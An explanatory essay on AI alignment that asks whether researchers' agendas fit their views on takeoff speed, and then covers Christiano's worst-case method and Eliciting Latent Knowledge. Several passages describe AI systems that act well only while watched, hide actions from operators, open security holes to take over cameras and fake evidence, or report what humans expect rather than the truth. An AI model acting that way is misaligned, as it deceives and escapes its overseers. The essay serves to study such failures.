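# Alignment researchers whose agenda appears to contradict their view of takeoff speed

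## Takeoff speed and the research it is expected to favour

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. Researchers in the field disagree about how quickly AI will improve once it becomes powerful, and many of them think this explains why they also disagree about which research is worth doing now. On the usual account, researchers who expect gradual improvement should favour experiments on current systems, and those who expect a sudden jump should favour theory worked out beforehand. Several prominent researchers do not fit this pattern. Whether they are inconsistent depends on exactly what they believe about speed, and the usual terms, "slow" and "fast", are rather misleading.

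### Takeoff, timelines and difficulty

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from greatly increasing human productivity to far exceeding human ability. A slow takeoff is continuous and lasts years, and weaker systems change the world before stronger ones arrive. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, or involves a sharp jump in ability with little warning. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, and neither determines how hard alignment is.

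A researcher who thinks transformative AI is forty years away can expect it to go from useful to overwhelming in a week or in five years. In either case, she can regard aligning it as ordinary engineering or as a problem nobody knows how to begin solving. All four combinations would still be open to her if she expected transformative AI next year.

Beliefs about timelines and takeoff speed can still be evidence about each other. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to state the strongest case for a view it associates with OpenAI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) The case includes the claim that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. Whether or not that claim is right, it only makes sense if when AGI arrives and how fast takeoff happens are different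 things.

### Measuring speed by world output

Writers on takeoff have used several scales, which define "fast" and "slow" differently. On the scale in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as reported by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure the time from the first AI near human level to AI far beyond people in almost all areas. They call takeoff fast if this takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades.

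Most of the later argument uses a definition from Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's language-model alignment team before founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined takeoff speed by how quickly world output doubles. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling starts before a four-year doubling has finished. He similarly expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

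Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100 percent. Suppose growth is 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent in successive years and then reaches 100 percent. Output multiplies by about 2.6 over the first four years, so a four-year doubling is complete before the year of 100 percent growth begins, and the takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3, 3, 3 and 5 percent before reaching 100 percent, output has risen by only 15 percent when that year begins, and the takeoff is fast. The word "finished" matters in the definition because any year in which output doubles also lies within a longer period in which it doubles.

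A slow takeoff would still be quick. On Bostrom's scale, a takeoff of the length Christiano has in mind is moderate. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer. He estimates that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems will follow within another year.

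### Christiano's and Yudkowsky's figures

Christiano, the best-known proponent of slow takeoff, has allowed a substantial chance that he is wrong about it. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in spring 2021, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at "maybe 25%" on his own economic definition, but warned that he was making up this and his other probabilities on the spot. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his figure as about one in three and presents him as the heir to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued the gradualist side earlier.

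In December 2021 he also told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that his best guess was one to five years between AI that has effectively doubled human productivity and AI that has made human labour obsolete. He thought this was relatively long by the standards of people who worry about alignment. He guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would see a "good chance" of it taking only one month.

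That was Christiano's guess about someone else. Yudkowsky had given his own number a few months earlier in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a long online exchange. He estimated that AI would take a month, or possibly an hour, to go from mediocre to great at improving itself. Christiano used different milestones, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading. Still, Christiano clearly expects the transition to take years, while Yudkowsky expects weeks.

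Only timelines, meaning the wait before takeoff, are measured in decades. Christiano told Filan there was a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI would let people do most things much faster within ten years, about a 25 percent chance within twenty and about a 50 percent chance within forty. He was less uncertain about how long takeoff would last, which he put at a few years, than about how long it would take to arrive.

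### Why one expects years and the other weeks

Christiano bases his estimate that takeoff will take years on how fast AI already improves. In 2021 he estimated that the cost of getting the same work out of an AI system halved in about a year. This matters little while AI does little of the world's work, but once AI systems substitute for human researchers, doubling their number is more like doubling the number of researchers. When AI systems first matched people at developing AI, progress would be only somewhat faster than with people alone, so the next doubling would take on the order of a year rather than a week.

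A takeoff can be continuous and still be over very soon. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano sketched a case in which AI doubles the pace of AI research as a whole, then doubles it again within six months, and again within another three. If the intervals kept halving forever, they would add up to one year.

The numbers rest on a claim about technology in general: before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. Yudkowsky accepted that the slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that it would have anything like a proportionate effect. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10 percent of the human impact on the environment. His other example was a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each generation of neutrons is 0.999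 times the size of the last but grows without limit at 1.001, even though the two piles of uranium are almost identical.

Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument in his 2018 essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make every version as useful as they can, so the machine equivalent of a chimpanzee would be very valuable. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still stumbled on a small design change that gave humans a huge range of abilities, and that AI developers could stumble on something similar. This reply shows that a jump is possible, but not that one is likely for systems that companies improve and sell year after year. The two men spent much of the exchange looking for a nearer-term prediction on which they would disagree.

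Part of the dispute is about economic growth. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until the world ended, because regulation and slow adoption would keep even very good technology from showing up in output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a related point without predicting catastrophe: AI might improve gradually for years yet have no major effect on the economy until it is close to transformative. That takeoff is fast if takeoff is defined by output, even though there could be years of weaker systems to study while world output stays on trend. This is a serious limitation of the definition for anyone choosing a research project, because they need to know whether there will be such systems and for how long.

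### Why speed seems to matter for research

An agenda is a sustained programme of work with a stated account of how it would reduce the risk from AI. Empirical alignment research consists of experiments on existing models meant to reveal or reduce misalignment. Its account is roughly that weak systems will fail in ways that do limited harm, that researchers will notice, work out the cause, change the training method and test the change, and that what they learn will carry over to the next, stronger system. This works only if the failures appear while there is still time to study them and resemble those of systems that could do irreversible damage.

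The most obvious benefit of a slow takeoff is more time. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the argument that slow takeoff is generally safer because people can observe and experiment with precursor systems before any of them can cause a catastrophe. The post on short timelines goes further and treats time during takeoff as more valuable than time before it. That seems right for experiments, since a model that is almost dangerous should be a better test subject than a much weaker one.

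With a fast takeoff, there may be no such model, or it may exist for only a few weeks, and the last harmless systems may be poor guides to the first harmful ones. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators. It would expect to be caught and so do nothing suspicious, whereas an AI certain of hiding everything would act. Operators who studied the earlier system would see good behaviour and wrongly conclude that the later one would behave well too. If so, researchers have to reason about systems that do not exist yet and finish the work before those systems arrive, which is why fast takeoff is associated with theoretical research.

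Takeoff speed seems to matter for governance too, because legislatures and treaty negotiators take years to act. They have at least some chance to react if AI visibly transforms the economy over three or four years. If the transformation takes a month, they have no time to react, so any rules would have to be in place already.

But speed directly affects only the half of this that concerns time. Christiano himself explained to Filan how a long run of visible failures might teach very little. He compared an AI system to an employee who cares only about getting a good performance review. When reviews are weekly, the employee fakes some numbers, and the employer finds out a week later. The employer then judges the work over a month, and the faking stops because it no longer improves the review. Lengthening the review period fixes each problem that appears, but the employee still cares only about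 the review. The only fraud left is the kind that no review would ever catch, for instance because the employees, who by now do nearly all the work, have taken control of the reviews. Society could spend years repairing every fault it observed without addressing the cause.

The Forum post suggests that researchers may not weigh the risk carefully at each small step of a slow takeoff, whereas a single obvious threshold would make them stop to assess it. The post bases this guess on a few examples, including the first nuclear bomb and the particle accelerators at CERN. If the guess is right, more time for experiments does not guarantee that anyone will act on the results.

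A fast takeoff could also favour experiments. If present-day models already show, in a mild form, the faults that would make their successors dangerous, experiments on them would be worth doing at once because there would be no time later. So although it is reasonable to presume that slow takeoff favours experiment and fast takeoff favours theory, this does not follow from the definitions.

### Two camps and the people who do not fit them

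Alignment researchers' views on takeoff speed do tend to go with the kind of research they favour. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher with her own mathematical agenda, described this tendency when she reviewed Christiano's published list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. She called one camp "Prosers", after prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI built with roughly the methods now in use. Prosers tend to be more optimistic, to give more credence to slow takeoff, and to value empirical work, such as reproducing a problem in the laboratory and iterating on the design. The other camp, "Poets", tend to be more pessimistic, to give more credence to fast takeoff, and to prefer solving problems on paper before anyone can observe them in an existing system.

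Kosoy classed Christiano and most people in the safety groups of AI companies as Prosers. She named Yudkowsky as the typical Poet, a label he has since rejected, and counted herself as a Poet too. She thought the disagreement over takeoff led to several others. But she added that few people are purists, and that almost nobody in the field thinks either experiments or theory developed in advance are worthless.

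Kosoy's account is one participant's sketch of her colleagues, not a survey, and it groups optimism with views on speed and method. Her own views show that these don't always go together. She finds a fairly fast takeoff plausible, as Poets do in her account, but her timelines are longer than Christiano's or Yudkowsky's. She is also more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because her timelines are longer and partly because she has confidence in her own research.

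Some larger exceptions are whole programmes of work. Christiano is the leading Proser on Kosoy's account, but in the session where he put fast takeoff at 25 percent, he also said that ARC's first hires would probably be people who wanted to work on his kind of theory. ARC took up worst-case alignment, the search for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story of serious misalignment. It began with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. MIRI and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a fast takeoff but work on governance, which is slow by nature. MIRI's work includes technical governance, research on technical ways for governments to monitor, restrict or halt AI development. Some researchers who also expect a fast takeoff spend their time on experiments with current models.

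## How to tell whether an agenda contradicts a takeoff view

A takeoff view is a prediction and an agenda is a course of action, so one cannot logically contradict the other. They conflict only if someone who believed the prediction would have had something better to do. Anyone who accuses a researcher of inconsistency is assuming that a better option existed, and quoting an old statement next to a list of current projects does not show that it did.

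### Five steps

A fair test has five steps:

1. Find a dated statement of the takeoff view in the researcher's own words, with a probability if there is one.
2. Work out how the agenda would reduce the risk from AI, and how much time and what kind of feedback that would take.
3. Find the reason the researcher gives for combining this view with this work.
4. Ask whether the same reason would excuse any agenda at all.
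5. Check whether the researcher's later conduct fits the reason.

The first step is necessary because a label like "gradualist" doesn't specify a probability. Christiano is the best-known gradualist, yet Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten learned only by talking to him that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. The probability also needs a definition of takeoff, since the probability of a sudden jump in world output may differ from that of a sudden jump in an AI's ability to deceive people.

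The second step concerns time and feedback, which are separate needs. A mathematician who thinks her theory will take fifteen years is relying on long timelines. If she finishes before takeoff begins, it hardly matters to her whether takeoff lasts a month or four years. An experiment on a current model might take only six months, but it is little use unless the model's more dangerous successors have the same faults. A campaign for a treaty may need both years of negotiation and a visible event that persuades governments to negotiate.

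Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect* that takeoff speed can change what a piece of research is for. If takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research and should just try to solve the technical problems. If takeoff is slow, many of the problems will appear first in weaker systems and companies will put a lot of work into them, so people who worry now should look for the parts that companies will neglect. Shlegeris came to think that developers would use the simple versions of several well-known alignment proposals anyway, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

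This gives someone who expects a slow takeoff a possible reason to do theory, because companies will run the obvious experiments without her. It is the kind of reason to look for in the third step, since it connects her takeoff view to her choice of work and also rules some work out, such as the simple version of debate. But she has to have given the reason herself. If a sympathetic reader supplies it, that shows that her view and her agenda are compatible, but not why she combines them.

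### Reasons that would excuse anything

Some defences, such as comparative advantage, would fit any agenda. A researcher may say that she does theory because she is better at it, which is probably true, since most people are better at the work they trained for. But if that were enough to justify her agenda, it would also justify experiments for an experimentalist and lobbying for a lobbyist, whatever they believed about takeoff.

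A researcher who defends her theoretical agenda by saying she is more productive at theory has a real reason once she compares how much more productive she is with how much more valuable experiments are on her view of takeoff. Suppose that, on that view, one experimental result is worth three theoretical ones. She should do theory if she can produce four theoretical results in the time one experiment takes her, but run the experiment if she can produce only two.

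Christiano gives some reason to insist on the comparison. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he complains that many projects intended to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties. He links this to people choosing whatever is most tractable without being too picky about which problems it helps with. A researcher who has drifted in this way could say she is following her comparative advantage just as easily as one who had made the comparison.

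The other general excuse is that nobody knows how takeoff will go, so the field should spread its effort over several possibilities, and somebody has to work on each one. Shlegeris reasons a little like this in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. He does not think it very likely that a terrorist will infiltrate the team labelling an AI's training data and poison the data. But he guesses that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible, and thinks it is probably worth some people's time to prevent them.

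That seems right as advice to a field, but it does not settle what any one person should do, because "some people" could be three or three hundred. A researcher who relies on it should be able to say roughly how much of each kind of work there ought to be and how much there is now. If she thinks a fifth of the field should do theory and only a twentieth does, she has a reason to do theory, but she loses that reason once the share passes a fifth. The justification is also weaker for an organisation than for one of its employees, since an organisation can divide its staff among several kinds of work.

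### Checking later conduct

A researcher's conduct is most informative when she said beforehand what would change her mind. In spring 2021, Christiano said he might do enough theory on his own to revise his view of how promising it was, and then make his first hires in another area. Readers can check later decisions against a remark like that. Similarly, someone who does theory because she expects companies to run the experiments should become more interested in experiments if the companies don't run them.

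Researchers' conduct can also mislead us about their views, because people change projects for money, colleagues or boredom, and may change their agenda long after they change their minds. Shlegeris says that he kept misunderstanding people who expected a slow takeoff even after they had mostly persuaded him. He had not noticed how much his picture of AGI's arrival still assumed a fast one. A researcher in that position may do work that contradicts her stated view for a year or two, even though she is sincere about both.

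### Three verdicts

The mildest verdict is that the agenda does not depend on takeoff speed, meaning the researcher would have about as much reason to pursue it if she changed her mind about takeoff. One can check by asking whether she should switch agendas if her probability of a fast takeoff rose from 10 to 90 percent.

If she ought to, the agenda depends on takeoff speed, but a stated reason may still reconcile it with her view. The reason must be specific enough to pass the fourth step, and her later conduct must not count heavily against it. The reason doesn't have to be correct. If she does theory because she wrongly believes that companies will do the experiments, her position is still consistent.

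Otherwise the conflict is unresolved. This applies to researchers who never gave a reason, gave one that would have justified any agenda, or gave a good one and then acted against it. It is a judgement about the public record and does not imply bad faith.

### How much the probability matters

A researcher who thinks a fast takeoff unlikely may still do best to prepare for one. Let f be her probability of a fast takeoff. Let A be the amount by which a year of theory does more good than a year of experiment if takeoff is fast, and D the amount by which it does less good if takeoff is slow. Theory has the higher expected value if

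f × A > (1 − f) × D,

which is the same as A/D > (1 − f)/f. At f = 25 percent, the right-hand side is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Theory therefore beats experiment if its advantage in fast worlds is more than three times its disadvantage in slow ones.

Suppose, with invented values, that a year of theory does 5 units of good in a fast takeoff and 2 in a slow one, while a year of experiment does 1 unit in a fast takeoff and 3 in a slow one. A is then 4 and D is 1. The expected value of theory is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.75, and that of experiment is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5. Theory is slightly better in expectation, although experiment would be better in the slow takeoff she thinks is three times as likely. If she instead gave a fast takeoff the one-in-three probability that Alexander reported for Christiano, the threshold would drop from three to two.

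For someone who puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 90 percent, the threshold is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. With the same invented values, theory is worth 4.7 units and experiment only 1.2. The remaining 10 percent chance of a slow takeoff is a poor defence for running experiments, because their advantage in slow worlds would have to be more than nine times theory's advantage in fast ones. A better defence is that theory has no advantage in fast worlds, perhaps because the theorists would not finish in time either. If experiments do more good at both speeds, they are the better choice whatever the value of f.

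The same calculation works for governance or any other approach, but the result depends heavily on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose the researcher who gives fast takeoff a 25 percent chance thinks that in half of slow takeoffs, experimenters would learn very little because the systems would learn to hide their faults, and that theory would have the same advantage there as in a fast takeoff. The chance of a world that favours experiment is then 37.5 percent rather than 75, and the threshold falls from 3 to 0.6. She can now prefer theory even if its advantage where it is better is somewhat smaller than its disadvantage where it is worse, without having changed her view of takeoff speed.

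### Where a little progress does most good

The good that any work does also depends on how likely things are to go well without it. Shlegeris suggests treating humanity's chance of success as a logistic function of the difference between how much alignment progress people have made and how hard the problem is. If z is that difference and p is the chance of survival, then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. The gain from a little more progress is its slope:

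dp/dz = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² = p(1 − p).

The last step holds because 1 − p equals e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope is 0.25 when p is 50 percent. When p is 1 percent or 99 percent, the slope is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 1/25 as steep, so a small advance does little good if the world is almost certainly safe or almost certainly lost.

Shlegeris credits the pessimist's side of this to Yudkowsky, who made the point in the MIRI dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. A security expert named Coral is asked to help a company whose trading drones are hopelessly insecure. She thinks the odds against it are 1,000,000 to 1 and that polite advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. That would make the company's chance five times as good, but it would still round to 0.0 percent. She says a project with a 15 percent chance would be on the right part of the curve. The same fivefold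 improvement in odds would raise that project's chance to about 47 percent.

An optimist who is unsure how hard alignment is might give a 70 percent chance to worlds where survival is 99 percent likely, 25 percent to worlds where it is 50 percent likely and 5 percent to worlds where it is 1 percent likely. Her overall estimate of survival is then about 82 percent. If a small advance raises the log-odds of survival equally in all these worlds, the benefit from each kind is proportional to its probability times the slope of the survival curve there. The 50 percent worlds contribute 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, the 99 percent worlds about 0.007 and the 1 percent worlds about 0.0005. Almost nine tenths of the benefit therefore comes from the 50 percent worlds, where survival is less likely than her overall estimate.

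Swapping the 70 and the 5 gives a pessimist who puts survival at about 18 percent. Almost nine tenths of her benefit also comes from the even worlds, which are better than she expects. So pessimists have a reason to prepare for surprisingly good worlds, just as optimists do for surprisingly bad ones. Shlegeris thinks this is basically why many prominent alignment researchers who put the chance of doom well below 50 percent focus on scenarios that are worse than they expect.

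This argument is about difficulty, so it is relevant to takeoff only through a researcher's estimate of her chances at each speed. The table shows three invented cases, assuming that an advance adds the same amount to z whether takeoff is fast or slow.

| Chance of fast takeoff | Survival if fast | Survival if slow | Share of the benefit from fast worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 95% | 64% |
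| 25% | 5% | 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 1% | 30% | 30% |

In the top row, someone expects a slow takeoff, but most of the benefit of her work comes from fast ones, because slow ones will probably go well anyway. In the next row, her takeoff view is the same, but she should almost ignore fast takeoffs because they are nearly hopeless. In the bottom row, someone is fairly sure takeoff will be fast but has most to gain from the small chance that it will be slow. A researcher's takeoff probability alone is therefore weak evidence of what she should work on.

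The logistic curve is an assumption, nobody has measured its slope, and real projects do not help equally everywhere. These doubts do not undermine the more modest point that effort has little effect where the outcome is nearly settled.

### Planning for one unlikely world

Pessimists can easily abuse this argument. If nearly all the benefit comes from worlds that are better than they expect, they may simply assume they are in one and plan accordingly. Christiano, agreeing with Yudkowsky, warns that people who reason that they might as well assume there is hope end up acting as if they live in "a specific unlikely world" where alignment is unrealistically easy. Even if alignment does turn out to be easy, he says, it will probably be easy in a different way from the one the researcher assumed.

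The pessimist's figures show how much this can reduce a project's expected gain. Suppose the 25 percent probability of her even worlds is split equally among ten different ways alignment might be manageable, at 2.5 percent each. A project that helps in only one of them has an expected gain of 0.025 × 0.25, or about 0.006, for each unit of progress. A project that makes only a fifth as much progress, but in every world, has an expected gain of about 0.014.

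The MIRI dialogue adds that people rarely stop at one such assumption. When Coral's friend suggests assuming that all the bad news is false, Coral replies that she could maybe see someone doing this once in a lifetime, but that the unlikely assumptions would build up very fast. If three independent assumptions each have a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is under 1 percent.

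Christiano recommends maximising the log odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). In the logistic model this equals z, so an advance of a given size adds the same amount whether the situation looks good or desperate. A researcher who follows this advice looks for work that would help in many different circumstances, and does not need to pretend that her chances are better than they are.

The third step of the test should account for this. A pessimist may assume that governments will cooperate because her plan can't succeed otherwise. That could be a good reason, but she should also say how likely she thinks cooperation is, what else would have to go right, and whether the work would be worth anything without it. Christiano's warning concerns worlds that are too easy, so it applies less obviously to people who assume the worst, though someone who prepares for one particular disaster can also guess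 wrong.

### Common errors

Many apparent contradictions arise because readers take "slow" takeoff to mean a leisurely one. Christiano thinks the wider intellectual world wildly overestimates how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition. He sees a real chance that this will take only months, which he thinks makes alignment harder. He also says that if the problem is severe and emerges quickly, it would be much better to have a plan that looks like it could work on paper. His interest in theory is therefore less at odds with his takeoff view than it would be if he expected decades of gradual progress.

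It is just as easy to confuse takeoff speed with timelines. The LessWrong writer Raemon admits in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that he did so for a long time, partly because Christiano expected both a smooth takeoff and a longer wait for it. Raemon now weakly expects a smooth takeoff to bring powerful AI sooner, since people would use each generation of AI to develop the next. In a sharp takeoff, they would not seriously apply AI to AI development until near the end. On that view, a researcher can expect a "slow" takeoff and still consider the work very urgent.

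A leader's opinions are poor evidence of what the staff believe. In spring 2021, Christiano said that his biggest disagreement with the people around him was about whether anyone could develop an alignment algorithm that really looked on paper as if it should just work. He put the chance at about even, and thought they were much more doubtful but still excited for him to try. Someone who was doubtful but excited could join his programme without sharing his reasons for it, let alone his view of takeoff. A researcher's choice of agenda therefore has to be tested against her own probabilities, whether she founded the programme or joined it.

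Quotations can also be out of date. In 2019, Christiano was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very large stakes, and COVID then lowered his confidence. Judging his later work by the 2019 figure would mean testing it against a belief he no longer held. It would be the same mistake to compare Shlegeris's current projects with something he wrote before he came round to slow takeoff. The view and the work should date from about the same time, allowing for the months it takes to wind down a project.

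The last error is to mistake a method's assumption for a forecast. Shlegeris gives the example of relaxed adversarial training, a proposed way to train a model not to misbehave even on inputs that its developers cannot construct. Researchers working on it assume that they have no interpretability tools, meaning tools for understanding what goes on inside a model. They assume this because they want a method that would work without such tools, not because they expect to lack them, much as a cryptographer designs a code on the assumption that someone is reading every message. Christiano makes the same distinction about his own work. His research concentrates on cases where almost every factor turns out badly, but he thinks that a lot of the chance of survival comes from easier worlds. Anyone who read his research problem as a prediction would wrongly conclude that he expects almost everything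 to go wrong and that this contradicts his belief in slow takeoff.

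## A slow-takeoff view and a worst-case programme: Christiano and eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano did several years of applied work on language models before he set up ARC to do theory. He has a doctorate from Berkeley's computer science theory group, according to *Paul Christiano*, a short biography published by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and began as part of ARC. At OpenAI he led the research for the paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. TIME, which interviewed him after he left OpenAI, counts him among the principal architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training then pushes the model towards outputs they would rate highly. This is among the most practically useful lines of alignment research, so it is a little surprising that he left to do theory.

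### From language models back to theory

In April 2021, Christiano announced in *Announcing the alignment research center* that he was now working full-time on ARC, a new non-profit. In a comment on his essay *My research methodology* (2021), he explained that he had stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied work going, and was returning to it for "a variety of reasons". He said the reason was definitely not that his years with language models had convinced him that the existing alignment algorithms were inadequate.

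His doubts about the algorithms were several years old. Until mid-2017 he thought that iterated amplification, his main proposal at the time, might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental extra ingredients, but he stayed in applied work for another three years. He says his views had been changing more slowly largely because he had turned to applied work in 2016. He also knows plenty of people who think that leaving theory then was unreasonable and that returning to it now would be too.

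A change in his view of takeoff might also explain the move. Days after announcing ARC, Christiano said in a public question-and-answer session that he had recently raised his probability of a fast takeoff. He was taking more seriously the possibility that each doubling of output would come four to eight times faster than the one before, instead of twice as fast. He thought current trends in solar panels, robotics and software might imply a takeoff faster than the industrial revolution if returns in those areas did not diminish. The timing suggests a link, but he did not connect this change to ARC, and he still thought a slow takeoff about three times as likely as a fast one.

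He also intended ARC's theory to be used in practice. In the same session he said the first projects were supposed to produce ideas, or ideally a whole algorithm, that worked well and that AI companies could adopt immediately. ARC would then publish the ideas, talk to the companies and perhaps help with implementation.

### Proposing an algorithm and trying to break it

In *My research methodology*, Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its makers and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ways of preventing this depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they generalise and how they change as they get larger. He wants a training algorithm that prevents it whatever those facts turn out to be, and he gives himself a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding one that appears to work.

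His method alternates between thinking of a training algorithm that might produce an aligned AI and trying to tell a plausible story in which the algorithm fails. It could fail by producing an egregiously misaligned AI, or by costing so much more than ordinary training that developers who used it would fall behind. If he finds such a story, he repairs the algorithm or discards it and starts again. If he can't, he fills in more details of the algorithm, which makes failures easier to spot. If he still couldn't find a failure once the algorithm was precise, it would be ready for people to build and test.

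He illustrates the method with three algorithms, starting with human feedback. An AI observes the world through cameras, and a model learns to predict what the cameras will show after any course of action. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for plans whose videos should rate well. This algorithm runs into trouble when the predictive model understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans then give the AI influence in ways no rater can see, perhaps by changing a few configuration files to open a security hole and sending an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The AI can use that influence to take over the cameras and show a fictional future that looks better than any real one. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually, but that it might take a long time. For his purposes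 it only has to be plausible, so he moves on to another algorithm.

Iterated amplification is meant to improve raters' judgements by having AI assistants point out consequences of a plan that people have missed. Those judgements then help to train better assistants. But if the main AI learned how the physical world works by testing an enormous number of possible models against an enormous amount of video, nobody could divide that work into questions small enough for assistants, and the intermediate results would be too large for an assistant to memorise. The finished model would still be very useful, since it could predict events off camera, such as what code a computer is running. Developers who refused to use it would lose out to competitors, but using it could again lead to plans that depend on off-camera events nobody can check.

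Imitative generalization therefore limits the search to models of the world that people can understand with the help of assistants. It looks for the model M with the highest value of

log P(M) + log P(data | M),

where the first term measures how plausible people find the model and the second how well they can predict the video with it. Christiano imagines that the best model describes everything in terms of atoms, and that it is easy to read the video data straight off the atoms. A further statement about which atoms make up a person would make the model more complicated and so lower the first term. It would leave the second unchanged, because the atoms already predict the video. The search would therefore drop the statement, although it is exactly what people need in order to judge the plan.

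This story turned out to be impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that contains that same computer. But Christiano found that the problem recurred if the AI used a coarser model whose concepts were unfamiliar to people, and he concluded that the failure could probably happen. When all his algorithms fail and he has no new ones, he checks the failure stories for contradictions in this way. If he finds none, he tries to combine the stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as a success.

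The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is convincing enough to send him back to designing algorithms. Christiano answered that he considers a story plausible until something proves it implausible, so his bar is "pretty low". He admitted that this standard is vaguer than the one in theoretical computer science, where an algorithm's worst case might be a particular graph that anyone can write down. He pointed out that early cryptographers also worked with informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions.

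### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies this method to a single problem. Mark Xu worked with Christiano at ARC, and Ajeya Cotra was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The paper's example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has too many sensors and mechanical devices for a person to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's predictor takes some camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI learns from their judgements which actions to take.

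This is the human feedback algorithm again, and it fails in the same way. Some plans keep a diamond on screen by replacing the real one with a fake or tampering with the camera. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently capable system might defeat those too. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also objects to adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a solution in the predictor's own computation. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must have worked out in some form what happened to the camera, and this is its latent knowledge. If people could ask whether the diamond was still in the room and get an answer based on this knowledge, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

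*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore adds a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious approach is to train the reporter only on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully on harder ones. The paper presents this as quite plausible at first sight, then describes two reporters that such training could produce.

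The direct translator expresses the predictor's information about the diamond in human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and the video and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer unless something fools the person.

| Scene | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
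| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after faking the camera picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only scenes like the first two, because people can't give reliable answers for the third. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce the difference between its answers and the human ones. Both reporters answer correctly in the first two kinds of scene, so the data doesn't favour the honest one, and adding more such scenes wouldn't help.

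Mistakes in the human labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and get 20 of them wrong. The human simulator reproduces all 20 mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator answers those 20 correctly and is marked wrong. Christiano and his co-authors mostly assume perfect labels, since the two reporters get the same score even then.

### Three repairs and how they fail

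The first repair is meant to distinguish the two reporters with better data. One person operates the vault and deliberately tries to fool the others, then labels the scene truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

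But training could produce a better simulator that imitates an ideally thorough observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. It would match the operator's labels whenever the direct translator did. It would fail only later, when the AI found an attack that relied on something no human knows, such as a way to corrupt a computer's memory through an unfamiliar property of transistors.

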